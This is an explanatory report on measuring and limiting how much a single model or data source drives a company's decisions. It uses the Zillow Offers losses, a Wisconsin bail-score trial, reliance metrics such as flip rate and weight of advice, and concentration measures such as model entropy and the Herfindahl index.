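# Limiting how far one model or data source drives a company's decisions, and how to switch it off and replace it

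## What does it mean for one model or data source to have too much influence?

Companies use statistical formulas, AI systems and purchased data to set prices, grant credit, hire people, trade and write code. Some come to rely on a single model or data source. An error in it then affects every decision based on it until somebody notices, and suddenly losing it can leave staff unable to do the work. The practical problems are how to measure this reliance, how far to limit it, and how to switch off the model or data source and carry on without it.

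### Zillow Offers

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought houses, renovated them and resold them within months. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business, after buying thousands of houses for more than it now expected to sell them for.

Zillow based its offers on computed prices. For years it had published the Zestimate, an automatic valuation of most homes, and in February 2021 it began using that figure as its opening cash offer on qualifying houses. Analysts also prepared offers by entering a house's details in a pricing spreadsheet, and a machine-learning algorithm returned an adjusted price. If the owner accepted, an inspector visited and Zillow deducted the cost of repairs.

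Zillow would not resell a house for some time after buying it, so a good offer required a good forecast. Fortune (2021) quoted the chief executive, Rich Barton, telling investors that the whole programme depended on "the need to forecast the price of homes accurately" three to six months ahead. On its earnings call, Zillow (2021) said it aimed to break even on each house, give or take 200 basis points, or 2% of the price. It instead gained 576 basis points in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 500 to 700 in the fourth.

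When it announced the closure, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and warned of another $240 million to $265 million in write-downs. The fourth-quarter write-downs were smaller than that because the houses resold for more than Zillow had expected. In its February shareholder letter, Zillow (2022) reported write-downs of $93 million for the fourth quarter and $405 million for the two quarters combined, slightly more than the sum of the separate figures. The division that held the business lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

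Barton broadly accepted that the model had failed. Inman (2021), a property news site, reported him saying that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible". In Zillow's *Form 8-K* (2021), a filing to the US securities regulator, the board gave a wider set of reasons, including unpredictable prices and shortages of renovation capacity.

Investors who sued the company, by contrast, allege that by early 2021 the algorithm's prices were too low to win over sellers in a fast-rising market, and that Zillow was missing its buying targets and losing ground to a rival, Opendoor. Their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) draws on press reports and unnamed former employees. It alleges that managers responded with Project Ketchup, as in "catch up", and had add-ons coded to raise the computed price automatically. One former employee estimated that these raised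 offers by 7 to 8% on average. Another recalled pricing a house at $800,000 and seeing the system add $75,000. He could change other values in the spreadsheet but not that one. He also said the add-ons reached 90% of offers by September 2021. Purchases rose from 1,856 houses in the first quarter to 9,680 in the third.

The two accounts are closer than the lawsuit suggests. Allen Parker, the finance chief, said on the earnings call that managers chose to speed up buying after the first quarter, when the forecasts were not keeping up with rising prices. Price growth then slowed. Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes the disputed steps as manual adjustments to improve the algorithms' accuracy. The employee who recalled the $75,000 believed, though he could give no specific basis for it, that the add-ons reflected the machine-learning team's own view of where prices would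 stand in 60 to 90 days, which would make the override itself a forecast.

Outside evidence doesn't settle the question either. Kahn (2021), in *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, reported a Bank of America check of more than 300 of the company's listings. The check supports the claim that Zillow overpaid, but a bad forecast and a generous add-on would both lead to overpayment. Opendoor's later losses are some evidence against blaming Zillow's managers alone. Opendoor wrote down $573 million a year after Zillow closed its house-flipping business, and *One Year Later* (2022), a comparison of the two companies, puts their losses per house at nearly the same level. Different managers with a different pricing system made much the same mistake, although in a different year's market.

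No court has yet decided who is right. The investors have won permission to sue as a class, and Real Estate News (2026) gives a trial date of 13 September 2027.

A bad forecast would call for limits on the model, while a bad add-on would call for limits on the people who can alter its output. The distinction matters less for the diagnosis, because either way a computed number drove the offers and was proved wrong only months later, when the houses would not resell at that price.

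### Influence, concentration and operational dependence

A *model* here is any system that turns data into a prediction, score, recommendation or action, such as a credit formula or a large language model. Zillow's add-on was part of a model because it was code that turned one price into a higher price. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a white paper by insurers and Oxford researchers, defines a model more narrowly, as a representation of a selected part of the world. It adds that how people use a model can matter far more for the outcome than its mathematics, which fits the Zillow case well.

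A *data source* supplies information used to make decisions, such as a credit bureau's file on a borrower, a price feed or a benchmark interest rate. It deserves the same scrutiny as a model, because even a sound model will give a wrong answer if its data is wrong.

*Influence* is how far decisions would differ if the model or source were absent or had given a different answer. It can't be inferred from how often people consult the system. If a manager opens the same forecast every morning but then does exactly what she would have done anyway, the forecast has no influence on her decisions.

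*Concentration* is how unevenly influence over a company's decisions is spread across its models and data sources. It differs from *operational dependence*, which is the company's inability to continue its work if one of them becomes unavailable.

An invented company, the example lender, shows how these last two can differ. It receives 10,000 loan applications a year, or 40 per working day. It buys one credit score from one bureau and pays an outside firm for a language model that summarises each applicant's file. An employee called an underwriter reads the summary, looks at the score, and approves or refuses the loan.

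The score drives this lender's decisions, and two applicants with the same income and debts can get different answers because of it. Yet the lender could drop it tomorrow, because its underwriters still know how to judge an application on income and debts. Its loans would be somewhat worse until it found a substitute. The summaries rarely change an answer, since an underwriter who read the full file would usually reach the same one. But they would be harder to drop, because the lender has hired only enough people to read summaries, and without them files would pile up the same afternoon. The Pentagon ran into this kind of dependence on a far larger scale with one AI model in 2026.

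So a company that ranks its systems by how many decisions they change will put the summaries near the bottom of the list and be surprised when the supplier has an outage. It will overlook the score if it considers only which failures would stop it working.

Influence can also become dependence. If the example lender's underwriters follow the score for five years, some will lose the ability to judge without it, and newer ones will never have learned. The consultancy BCG calls a version of this "cognitive lock-in", in which staff rely on a model's reasoning until switching looks too risky to attempt. One of its warning signs is a team that can no longer explain its decisions. That seems sensible to watch for, though BCG doesn't measure how often it happens.

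### What an unnoticed failure can cost

Suppose the bureau changes something in its systems and the score goes wrong without anyone noticing. The possible damage is a product of four quantities:

**exposure = decisions per day × flip rate × days until stopped × loss per wrongly changed decision**

The *flip rate* is the share of all decisions that change once the decision-maker sees the model's output. A company can measure it by recording decisions before and after the output appears. Suppose the example lender's score has a flip rate of 35% and a fault that lasts 30 working days, and each wrong decision loses $2,000. The score changes 14 decisions a day (40 × 0.35), or 420 over the 30 days, so the exposure is $840,000 (420 × $2,000).

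This is an upper bound because it treats every changed decision as wrong. A faulty score will still be right about many applicants, and some of the changes will improve on the underwriter's initial judgment. If one in four changed decisions were wrong, the loss would be $210,000. Companies seldom know that fraction in advance, so the estimate starts from the upper bound.

This bound holds only if the flip rate and the loss per decision stay the same. The 35% flip rate comes from a period when the score was working. A broken score may disagree with underwriters more often, and if the fault pushed the flip rate to 60%, the same calculation would give $1.44 million. It may also produce answers so odd that underwriters ignore it, which would lower the rate. The loss per decision can also change, and for many decisions at once, as when the same slowdown in price growth hit all of Zillow's houses.

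The number of decisions per day is easy to overlook because it grows when business is going well. Based on purchase figures in the investors' complaint, Zillow bought about 21 houses a day in the first quarter of 2021 and about 105 a day in the third. The same pricing error per house therefore cost about five times as much for each day it went uncorrected.

In the formula, "days until stopped" runs until the last commitment based on the system's recommendations has gone through or lapsed. Zillow had paused new purchases by mid-October 2021, but it bought 8,594 more houses in the fourth quarter because it had already agreed to buy them.

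A company can lower its exposure by capping the volume that passes through one system, giving the output less weight, catching faults sooner or restricting the model to smaller amounts. Each of these reduces one factor, and because the factors multiply, halving any one halves the exposure. The easiest factor to halve is often not the model's influence. If the example lender could spot a bad score and stop using it in five days instead of 30, its exposure would fall to $140,000 with no change in the flip rate.

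The formula leaves out operational dependence. If the lender's summaries changed only one decision in 50, their exposure over the same 30 days would be $48,000, but that figure doesn't account for 40 unread files a day. A company has to assess separately how much stopping would disrupt its work.

### When heavy reliance is rational

There is a good case for letting one model dominate if it is much better than the alternatives, because decisions made without it will be worse on average. Even the insurance working party, which focuses on the dangers of models, calls their benefits undeniable. It says models give insurers a consistent way to compare very different risks and make cover more affordable by lowering the cost of capital.

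The cost of splitting decisions between models is easy to underestimate. Suppose the example lender's current score leads to a wrong decision on 5% of applications and the next-best score on 8%. Sending half of the year's applications to the second score would add 150 wrong decisions, or $300,000, every year to protect against a failure that may never happen. If the two scores fail equally often and independently, the lender would have twice as many failures, each half the size, so its average loss from them would stay the same. Splitting decisions makes sense for a company that one large loss would put out of business, or for one that uses the second score to detect faults in the first, but it may be a waste for others.

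BCG argues that companies shouldn't depend on a single AI supplier, because no chief executive would build a critical supply chain around one supplier. The comparison is fair for operational dependence, where the worry is that deliveries stop, but weaker for influence. Using a second supplier of the same component barely lowers quality, whereas a second-best model gives somewhat worse answers every day that the best model is working properly. BCG itself grants that lock-in can come from rational decisions by both the provider and the customer.

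Cutting a model's influence hands the decision to something else that may be worse. If the investors are right, Zillow's losses came from people who overruled the algorithm, and the company would have bought fewer houses at lower prices if it had stuck to the computed price.

How much influence is too much depends on how long the model could be wrong before anyone found out and what it would cost to stop using it. Barton's reasons for closing Zillow Offers fit this fairly well. He told investors that Zillow could fix its forecasting in most markets. But he would not accept the same volatility at ten or twenty times the size, which the business needed to be profitable, because a bad stretch could then put the whole company at risk. The forecasts would have played no larger part in each offer under that plan than they had before.

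For the same reason, no fixed percentage of decisions can define too much influence. Take two more invented lenders, each making 40 decisions a day with $2,000 at stake in each. At the first, a score changes 60% of decisions, but staff would notice a fault within five working days and could return to their old rules at once, so the lender's exposure is $240,000. At the second, a score changes only 10% of decisions, but nobody would notice a fault until loans began to default a year later (about 250 working days), so the exposure is $2 million.

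## How can a company measure how much a model drives a decision?

A company can't calculate the flip rate in the exposure formula from its ordinary records. These usually show the model's recommendation and the final decision, but not what the reviewer would have decided without the model.

### Agreement and override rates

The *agreement rate* is the share of final decisions that match the model's recommendation. It is easy to compute, but it is the weakest measure of influence because two competent reviewers of the same file will often reach the same answer independently. A 92% agreement rate could mean that reviewers copy the model, or that they would have made the same decisions in 92% of cases without it.

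The *override rate* is the share of cases in which a person departs from the recommendation. When there are only two possible decisions, it equals 100% minus the agreement rate, so it has the same defect. It also combines overrides of correct advice with overrides of incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time, participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. Since the advice was wrong in 25% of trials, participants followed about 61% of the wrong advice, which can't be calculated from the override rate alone.

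Asking staff how much they trust a model doesn't tell a company much about how far it drives their decisions. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) rated language models as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. But the donations of people advised by a model did not differ from those of people who had human advice or none.

### Recording the decision before and after

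A company can find out what a reviewer thinks by asking for their decision before showing them the model's output. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes access to this earlier judgment when studying reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the idea to "judge-advisor" experiments, in which psychologists studied how people use advice from one another.

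If the judgment is a number, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

**weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)**

Suppose a reviewer puts an applicant's risk of default at 4%, then sees the model's estimate of 10% and settles on 8.5%. The weight of advice is (8.5 − 4) / (10 − 4), or 0.75, because the reviewer moved three quarters of the way to the model's estimate. A reviewer who ignored the model would score 0, and one who adopted its estimate would score 1. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, prints the fraction upside down, so copying its formula would give this reviewer 1.33.

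The measure is unreliable when the model's estimate is close to the reviewer's first estimate. If the model's estimate had been 4.1% and the reviewer had drifted from 4% to 4.5%, the score would be 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. If the model's estimate had been exactly 4%, the score would be undefined, even though the match might have made the reviewer more confident.

Researchers deal with this by trimming their data, which affects the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a weight of advice of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. It excludes cases where the advice and the first estimate were less than five units apart, and forces the remaining ratios to lie between 0 and 1. Fitting one weight to all the forecasts instead gives 0.55 for the human expert. A company that tracks this number should therefore fix its trimming rule in advance. A changed estimate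 also may not change the decision. Moving an estimate from 4% to 8.5% changes the decision if the lender refuses anyone above 8%, but not if it refuses only those above 12%.

For yes-or-no decisions, the company can count how many decisions change after staff see the model's output. Suppose the fictional example lender treats a credit score of 620 or more as a recommendation to approve. Its underwriters record a decision on each of 1,000 applications, then see the score and decide again. They agree with the model in 570 cases before seeing the score and in 920 afterwards. All 350 changes are towards the model's recommendation, with 210 refusals becoming approvals and 140 approvals becoming refusals.

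| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 920 of 1,000 | 92% | How often does the final decision match the model? |
| Flip rate | 350 of 1,000 | 35% | How many decisions change once underwriters see the model's output? |
| Switch fraction | 350 of 430 | 81% | When an underwriter disagrees at first, how often does the model prevail? |
| Change in approval rate | (210 − 140) of 1,000 | 7 points | How many more applicants get a loan? |

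*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the *switch fraction* using only the cases where the person first disagreed with the model, of which there are 430 here. The agreement rate is much higher than the flip rate because it includes 570 cases in which the model changed nothing.

The flip rate belongs in the exposure formula, but the switch fraction better predicts what happens if the model breaks. Suppose a faulty score contradicted the underwriters' first judgment in 700 cases instead of 430. If they still switched to the model's answer 81% of the time, they would change about 570 decisions, and the flip rate would rise to 57%.

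The approval rate is the figure most likely to appear in a manager's monthly report, but it shows little of this influence. The lender approves only 70 more applicants than before, although 350 got a different answer.

A study of cancer treatment, *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, had a similar result. Evaluators chose radiation doses without AI help and then with it. They changed 57% of 72 decisions for lung cancer and 47% of 72 for liver cancer, yet most tests comparing the two sets of doses found no significant effect. Each test covered only eight or nine decisions, so the tests could have missed a real shift in the average dose.

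Tasks with similar agreement rates can also have very different switch fractions. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people advice from three AI advisers. When the advisers all agreed, participants' final answers matched the advice 97% of the time in one task and 91% in another, but the switch fractions were 84% and 56%.

When a lender records a decision before and after showing the score, an underwriter who knows the score is coming may give a careless first answer, and one who has written down an answer may defend it. Some underwriters would change their minds on a second look even without the model. The lender can estimate how many by asking for a second decision in some cases without showing the score. In the invented data, none of the 570 decisions that first matched the model changed to disagree with it, so second thoughts probably explain few of the changes.

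Long experience with a model is harder to correct for. Underwriters who have used the same score for five years may have learned to rate risks the way it does. If so, their "unaided" answers already reflect its influence, and the flip rate comes out too low.

### Withholding the output at random

A company can instead hide the model's output in randomly chosen cases and compare the decisions in those cases with the rest. Nobody has to commit to an answer before seeing the output, but the company can't see which individual decisions the model changed.

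A company that hides recommendations in some cases should still compute them. If the example lender hid the score in half its cases and compared only approval rates, it would find the same difference of only 7 points. If it also checked how often decisions matched the score, it would find 57% agreement where the score was hidden and 92% where it was visible. This 35-point difference equals the flip rate because every decision that changed did so to match the score. If some had changed to disagree with the score, the difference would understate the flip rate.

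The hidden group can be small. Hiding the score in 5% of the lender's 10,000 annual applications would give 500 hidden cases. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, would be about 2 points. If underwriters made five more mistakes per 100 applications without the score, the test would lead to 25 extra wrong decisions a year and cost $50,000. That cost is not negligible, but it is small compared with the lender's possible exposure of $840,000.

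### The Dane County trial

Courts have run this test on real decisions. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first randomised field trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects judges. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return to court) or require cash bail.

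The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to rate three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and prosecutors could not manipulate them, so it was effectively random whether the judge received the score.

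The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The early analysis covers 1,891 people, counting only each person's first arrest in the study. The judge saw the score for 948 of them but not for the other 943. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 people in each group, or 74.4% with the score and 74.8% without it. The researchers concluded that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. They found some evidence, which they called only suggestive, that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high risk ratings.

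However, the totals don't show every change in the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the score's recommendation, including recommendations the judge never saw. The judge's decisions matched 659 of 943 hidden recommendations (69.9%) and 716 of 948 visible ones (75.5%), an increase of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0.

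Their counts also show that the totals barely moved because the score pushed decisions in both directions and the changes almost cancelled out. When the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge required cash in 14.9% of cases without the score and 11.4% with it. When the recommendation was cash bail, that share rose from 43.3% without the score to 51.6% with it.

These figures also give a rough switch fraction. The judge disagreed with about 30% of recommendations when they were hidden, and showing them reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points. If seeing a recommendation never turned the judge against it, showing the recommendations changed about 19% of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a similar inference for experiments that did not record people's first answers, but it does so separately for each case, using many people's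 decisions. A court makes only one decision per case, so the 19% is a cruder estimate.

Some of the score's influence may fall on borderline cases. PBS Wisconsin reported a hearing in the county at which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. Asmus, the official deciding the case, called it "a close call" and followed the score, ordering a signature bond. The remark doesn't show whether Asmus would have decided differently without the score.

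*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, again found that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a risk rating of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the score was available and 58% when it was not. New crimes, missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly. The researchers tentatively suggest that the score was poor at separating risky people from safe ones and that bail itself deterred few people. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested.

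### Did the score improve the judge's decisions?

A company will find it difficult to tell whether a model's influence is beneficial, because its decisions determine which outcomes it can observe. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the same decision system that the evaluators want to improve.

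Randomisation avoids part of the problem. In the published version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) reason that both groups contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. If the judge releases more of these people when the score is visible, fewer of them must have faced needless cash bail. Researchers can therefore calculate how the error rate changed without knowing the error rate itself.

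The analysis found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. Following the score automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. Llama3, a language model now several generations old, also did worse than the judge. The analysis uses interim data and is meant to illustrate the method. Still, the result is a warning for companies that treat a high flip rate as proof that a model improves decisions.

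A sister trial in Utah provides a check on the Dane County result. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they did not see the score and 23.6% when they did. They were much harsher than the score, so their decisions matched its recommendations only about 42% of the time without it and 48% with it. Both rates are far below Dane County's, but the score raised agreement by about the same amount as in Dane County, 6 points.

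*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

Withholding a model's output at random may change how people use the model. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that a judge who sees a score in only half the cases may ignore it for the sake of consistency. The trial would then underestimate the effect of showing the score every time. The Dane County data they examined also covers only one judge, which makes it hard to generalise to other judges.

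*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) gives some reason to expect the opposite. Experts whose AI always gave advice became less willing to accept it, while those whose AI sometimes abstained stayed about as willing as before. The evidence is weak because the main estimate for experts who had first answered wrongly just missed statistical significance. A company can check for either effect by hiding the model's output in 5% of cases for some reviewers and 50% for others, then comparing how the two groups respond to the outputs they do see.

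### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

A company that can't randomise may still be able to use a cut-off it already has. The example lender's screen recommends approval for scores of 620 and above. Applicants who score 619 and 620 are nearly identical but get different recommendations.

Suppose the lender approves 41% of applicants just below the line and 68% of those just above it. Most of that 27-point jump is probably due to the recommendation. Analysts refine the estimate by fitting a trend on each side of the line, so that they don't mistake the effect of a slightly better score for the effect of the recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention several earlier court studies that used thresholds this way.

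The method uses old records, so it doesn't require an experiment on applicants. But it measures influence only near the line, where underwriters may be least sure. The result could be very different for someone who scores 450. The method also measures the effect of the recommendation, not of the score as a whole, because underwriters can see the score on both sides of the line.

The comparison fails if staff can move applicants above the 620 cutoff, for instance by correcting an income figure and rerunning the score. It also fails if something else, such as the interest rate, changes at 620.

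### How far people follow language models

Experiments with chatbots have found much stronger effects than the court trials. Wharton researchers Shaw and Nave let participants consult a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 people, those who used the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

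Those follow rates differ from flip rates because they cover only the questions on which people chose to open the chatbot, and many participants would have been wrong without it. Accuracy better measures the damage. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people answered about 46% of questions correctly without AI, 71% when its advice was right and 31% when it was wrong. On average, then, faulty advice turned at least 15 in every 100 answers from right to wrong.

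A later experiment used a model that was usually wrong, so that participants could not defend relying on it as sensible delegation. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that accuracy was 9% with access to the model and 27% without it. Paying participants for correct answers raised accuracy with the model to only 16%.

AI recommendations can also greatly change hiring decisions. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, describes an experiment in which people without AI help chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. People who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

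A company can't use any of these figures in place of its own. A quiz participant with little at stake may follow advice that an experienced underwriter would question, and the bail judge ignored most of the recommendations that the judge disagreed with. But an underwriter with 40 files to finish may behave more like the quiz participant.

A model's influence also includes how much a decision would change if the model gave a different answer. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) shows how to test this. Its participants choose a pension portfolio, see a recommendation from one of two models and may then revise their choice. GPT-4 Turbo recommends riskier portfolios than GPT-4o. Some participants also see a written rationale, so the design can separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the explanation. A company could run the same test with two models whose advice it considers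 equally defensible.

### Removing one input from an automated process

When no person is involved in a decision, the company can rerun old cases and see exactly what changes. In a *leave-one-out test*, it removes one input, keeps everything else the same and counts the decisions that change.

Suppose the example lender approves small loans automatically, using a credit bureau file, a bank transaction feed and the applicant's stated income. It reruns 1,000 old applications without the bureau file, and 20 decisions change. It then restores the file and removes the bank feed, and 20 decisions change again. Each source appears to drive 2% of decisions.

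Then it removes the bureau file and the bank feed together, and 300 decisions change. Both sources contain evidence of missed payments, so either can substitute for the other. A company that tests sources only one at a time will miss the influence of correlated inputs like these.

*Shapley values* are one way to divide the joint effect among the inputs. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out a group's winnings among its members. The method adds the inputs in every possible order, records how much each one contributes when added, and averages each input's contributions.

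With stated income always present, 700 of the lender's decisions match the full system's if it has neither of the other sources, 980 match if it has either one, and all 1,000 match if it has both. Adding the bureau file first therefore accounts for 280 decisions, and adding it last accounts for 20:

**Shapley value of the bureau file = (280 + 20) / 2 = 150 decisions**

The bank feed also gets 150, and the two values add up to the full 300. The number of combinations doubles with each extra input, so ten inputs require 1,024 versions of the system and 30 require more than a billion. Companies with many inputs usually have to estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which inputs can be added.

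An even split is convenient for a report but can mislead a risk manager, because no single failure would change the 150 decisions it assigns to each source. Losing the bureau file alone would change 20 decisions, and losing both sources would change 300. If both sources could fail together, perhaps because they buy data from the same supplier, the lender should test removing them as a group and use the figure of 300.

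The result also depends on how the lender removes the source. It could leave the field blank, fill in an average value or retrain the model without the source. A blank field shows what would happen if the feed suddenly failed. Retraining shows what the lender would lose if the source disappeared permanently, and usually gives a smaller number because the new model makes better use of the remaining data. Filling in averages can create impossible applicants, such as someone with a perfect payment history and a mediocre credit file, and the model's outputs for them may mean little.

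Removing a source also does not test what happens when the source is present but wrong. The lender can test that by adding 40 points to every credit score and counting the decisions that change.

Language models complicate these tests because they may give different answers to the same input, so the company should first rerun the cases with nothing removed. If 4% of decisions change in that rerun and 6% change when the source is removed, the source's effect is closer to 2% than to 6%.

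### The records to keep

Most of these measures need facts that a company can't reconstruct later. For each case, it should save the input data as it stood at the time, the model's version and output, and, for a language model, the full prompt. It should also save the reviewer's first and final decisions, the time of each, and whether the reviewer opened the output. If the company withheld the output, it should save what the reviewer would have seen. Once the result is known, such as whether the borrower repaid, it should add that too.

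The logged times help identify first answers that reviewers entered without reading the file, such as those entered in three seconds. If people or other software can adjust the output, the log must keep both the original and the adjusted version. In the Zillow case, such a record could help show how much of each offer came from the forecast and how much from the add-ons.

### When the model writes the memo

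The influence of the example lender's language model is harder to measure. The model gives no score or recommendation, only a summary of the file. Underwriters form their opinions after reading this summary, which determines which facts come first and which are missing, so the lender can't record what they thought before seeing the model's output.

The lender could still randomly assign one underwriter to read the summary and another to read the full file, then compare their decisions. But underwriters disagree even when they read the same file, so the lender also needs pairs in which both read the full file. If those pairs disagree on 12% of cases and the mixed pairs on 14%, the summaries account for roughly 2 percentage points of disagreement. To measure that difference with a standard error of 1 point, the lender would need about 2,260 pairs of each kind. That is a lot of double reading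 to detect a small effect for a company with 10,000 applications a year, though a large effect would take far fewer pairs to detect.

A cheaper method is to compare what the model wrote with what people write afterward. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) studied people who discussed a dilemma with a language model and then wrote advice about it. The study compared each person's advice with the messages that person had received, and with messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. The advice was closer to the person's own conversation, which suggests that the writer had picked up more than the subject matter. The advice also became more narrowly focused, with no corresponding change in length or vocabulary.

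The lender could compare an underwriter's notes with the summary they read and with another summary of the same file. This would miss any slant the model gives to every summary, because both would share it. Similar wording also doesn't prove that the summary changed the decision.

If the model suggests individual passages for a memo, the company can log which ones the writer keeps. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) had students accept or reject each of eight AI writing suggestions, some of them deliberately flawed, such as an invalid interpretation of results. A lender could plant similar errors in practice files to see how many reach the final memo.

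Omissions leave no such trace, because the underwriter's notes will look sensible even if the summary left out, for example, that the applicant had just lost their job. To find these cases, someone has to read a sample of full files, list the facts that should have affected the decision, and check whether the summary included them.

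## How can it measure concentration across all its decisions?

A flip rate describes one model's effect on one kind of decision. To measure how much it relies on a model or data source overall, a company has to list its decisions, record which models and sources feed each one, weight the decisions by what is at stake, and add up the results.

### Listing the decisions and what feeds them

The list should contain kinds of decision, so "approve or refuse a loan" is one entry no matter how many applications arrive. Companies easily forget choices that people don't think of as decisions, such as the order in which staff open files or a filter that rejects incomplete forms before anyone reads them.

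The company records the models and data sources behind each decision, including spreadsheets, AI features inside office software and chatbots that employees consult unofficially. Purchase records don't show this reliably, because companies buy models they barely use. Bermuda's large insurers, for example, estimate losses from hurricanes and other disasters with catastrophe models from two main vendors, AIR and RMS. According to the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025), 34.8% of them licensed both vendors' models in 2024, but only 13.3% used both to add up their possible losses. The percentages suggest that fewer insurers answered the question about use, so the gap is approximate. Even so, a list of licences would have made many of these insurers look more diversified than they were.

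A simple way to measure what is at stake is to multiply the number of decisions a year by the loss from a wrong one. Multiplying the result by the share of decisions a model changes gives the model's influence in dollars. The table does this for the fictional lender, with invented figures.

| Decision | At stake each year | Model or source | Share of decisions it changes | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
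| Approve or refuse a loan | 10,000 × $2,000 = $20 million | Credit score | 35% | $7.0 million |
| Approve or refuse a loan | (as above) | File summaries | 2% | $0.4 million |
| Set the interest rate | 6,000 × $500 = $3 million | Credit score | 40% | $1.2 million |
| Set the interest rate | (as above) | Benchmark interest rate | 20% | $0.6 million |
| Choose how to chase an overdue loan | 1,000 × $2,000 = $2 million | Collections model | 40% | $0.8 million |

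The last column adds up to $10 million. The credit score accounts for $8.2 million of that, or 82%, because it affects both approvals and interest rates. The collections model accounts for 8%, the benchmark rate for 6% and the summaries for 4%. The dollar figures only put different models on a common scale and aren't forecasts of losses.

If the lender had counted changed decisions without weighting them by stakes, the benchmark rate's share would have been 16% instead of 6%, because the lender sets many interest rates but loses little on each mistake.

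Rare, large decisions are the hardest to include. Suppose the lender's directors read an outside firm's economic forecast once a year before deciding how much to borrow, with $5 million at stake. One decision a year is too few to calculate a flip rate. If the directors ignore the forecast, the credit score keeps its 82% share. If they always follow it, the forecast has $5 million of influence and the score's share drops to 55%. The lender should report that range, and could narrow it over time by asking directors to write down a figure before they read the forecast.

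The table also treats each model's effect as separate. Where two inputs can substitute for each other, like the bureau file and the bank feed in the lender's automatic approvals, the lender should enter their joint effect. The table also needs a column for operational dependence, showing how long the work could continue without each system. The summaries would probably rank highest on operational dependence.

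### Reducing the shares to one number

*Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* offers a way to express such shares as a single figure. The paper came from a collaboration between the insurer Amlin and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks. It had 30 contributors from universities and industry, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). They included employees of AIR and RMS, the vendors whose models dominate in Bermuda.

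The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party calls its measure "model entropy". If a company has *n* models and *x* stands for each model's share of the total influence, then:

**model entropy = −(sum of x ln x) / ln n**

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The result is 0 if one model has all the influence and 1 if every model has equal influence.

The working party gives the example of a company with three models, one with five times the influence of each of the others. The company might use that model for everything and consult the other two only in special cases. The models' shares of influence are 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7. The large model contributes 0.240 to the sum and each small one contributes 0.278, for a total of 0.796. Dividing by ln 3, or 1.099, gives an entropy of 0.72.

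The *Herfindahl index*, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market, is simpler. It is the sum of the squared shares:

**Herfindahl index = (5/7)² + (1/7)² + (1/7)² = 27/49 = 0.55**

A higher index means more concentration, with 1 as the maximum. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally influential models that would produce the same index. For this company's three models, that number is about 1.8.

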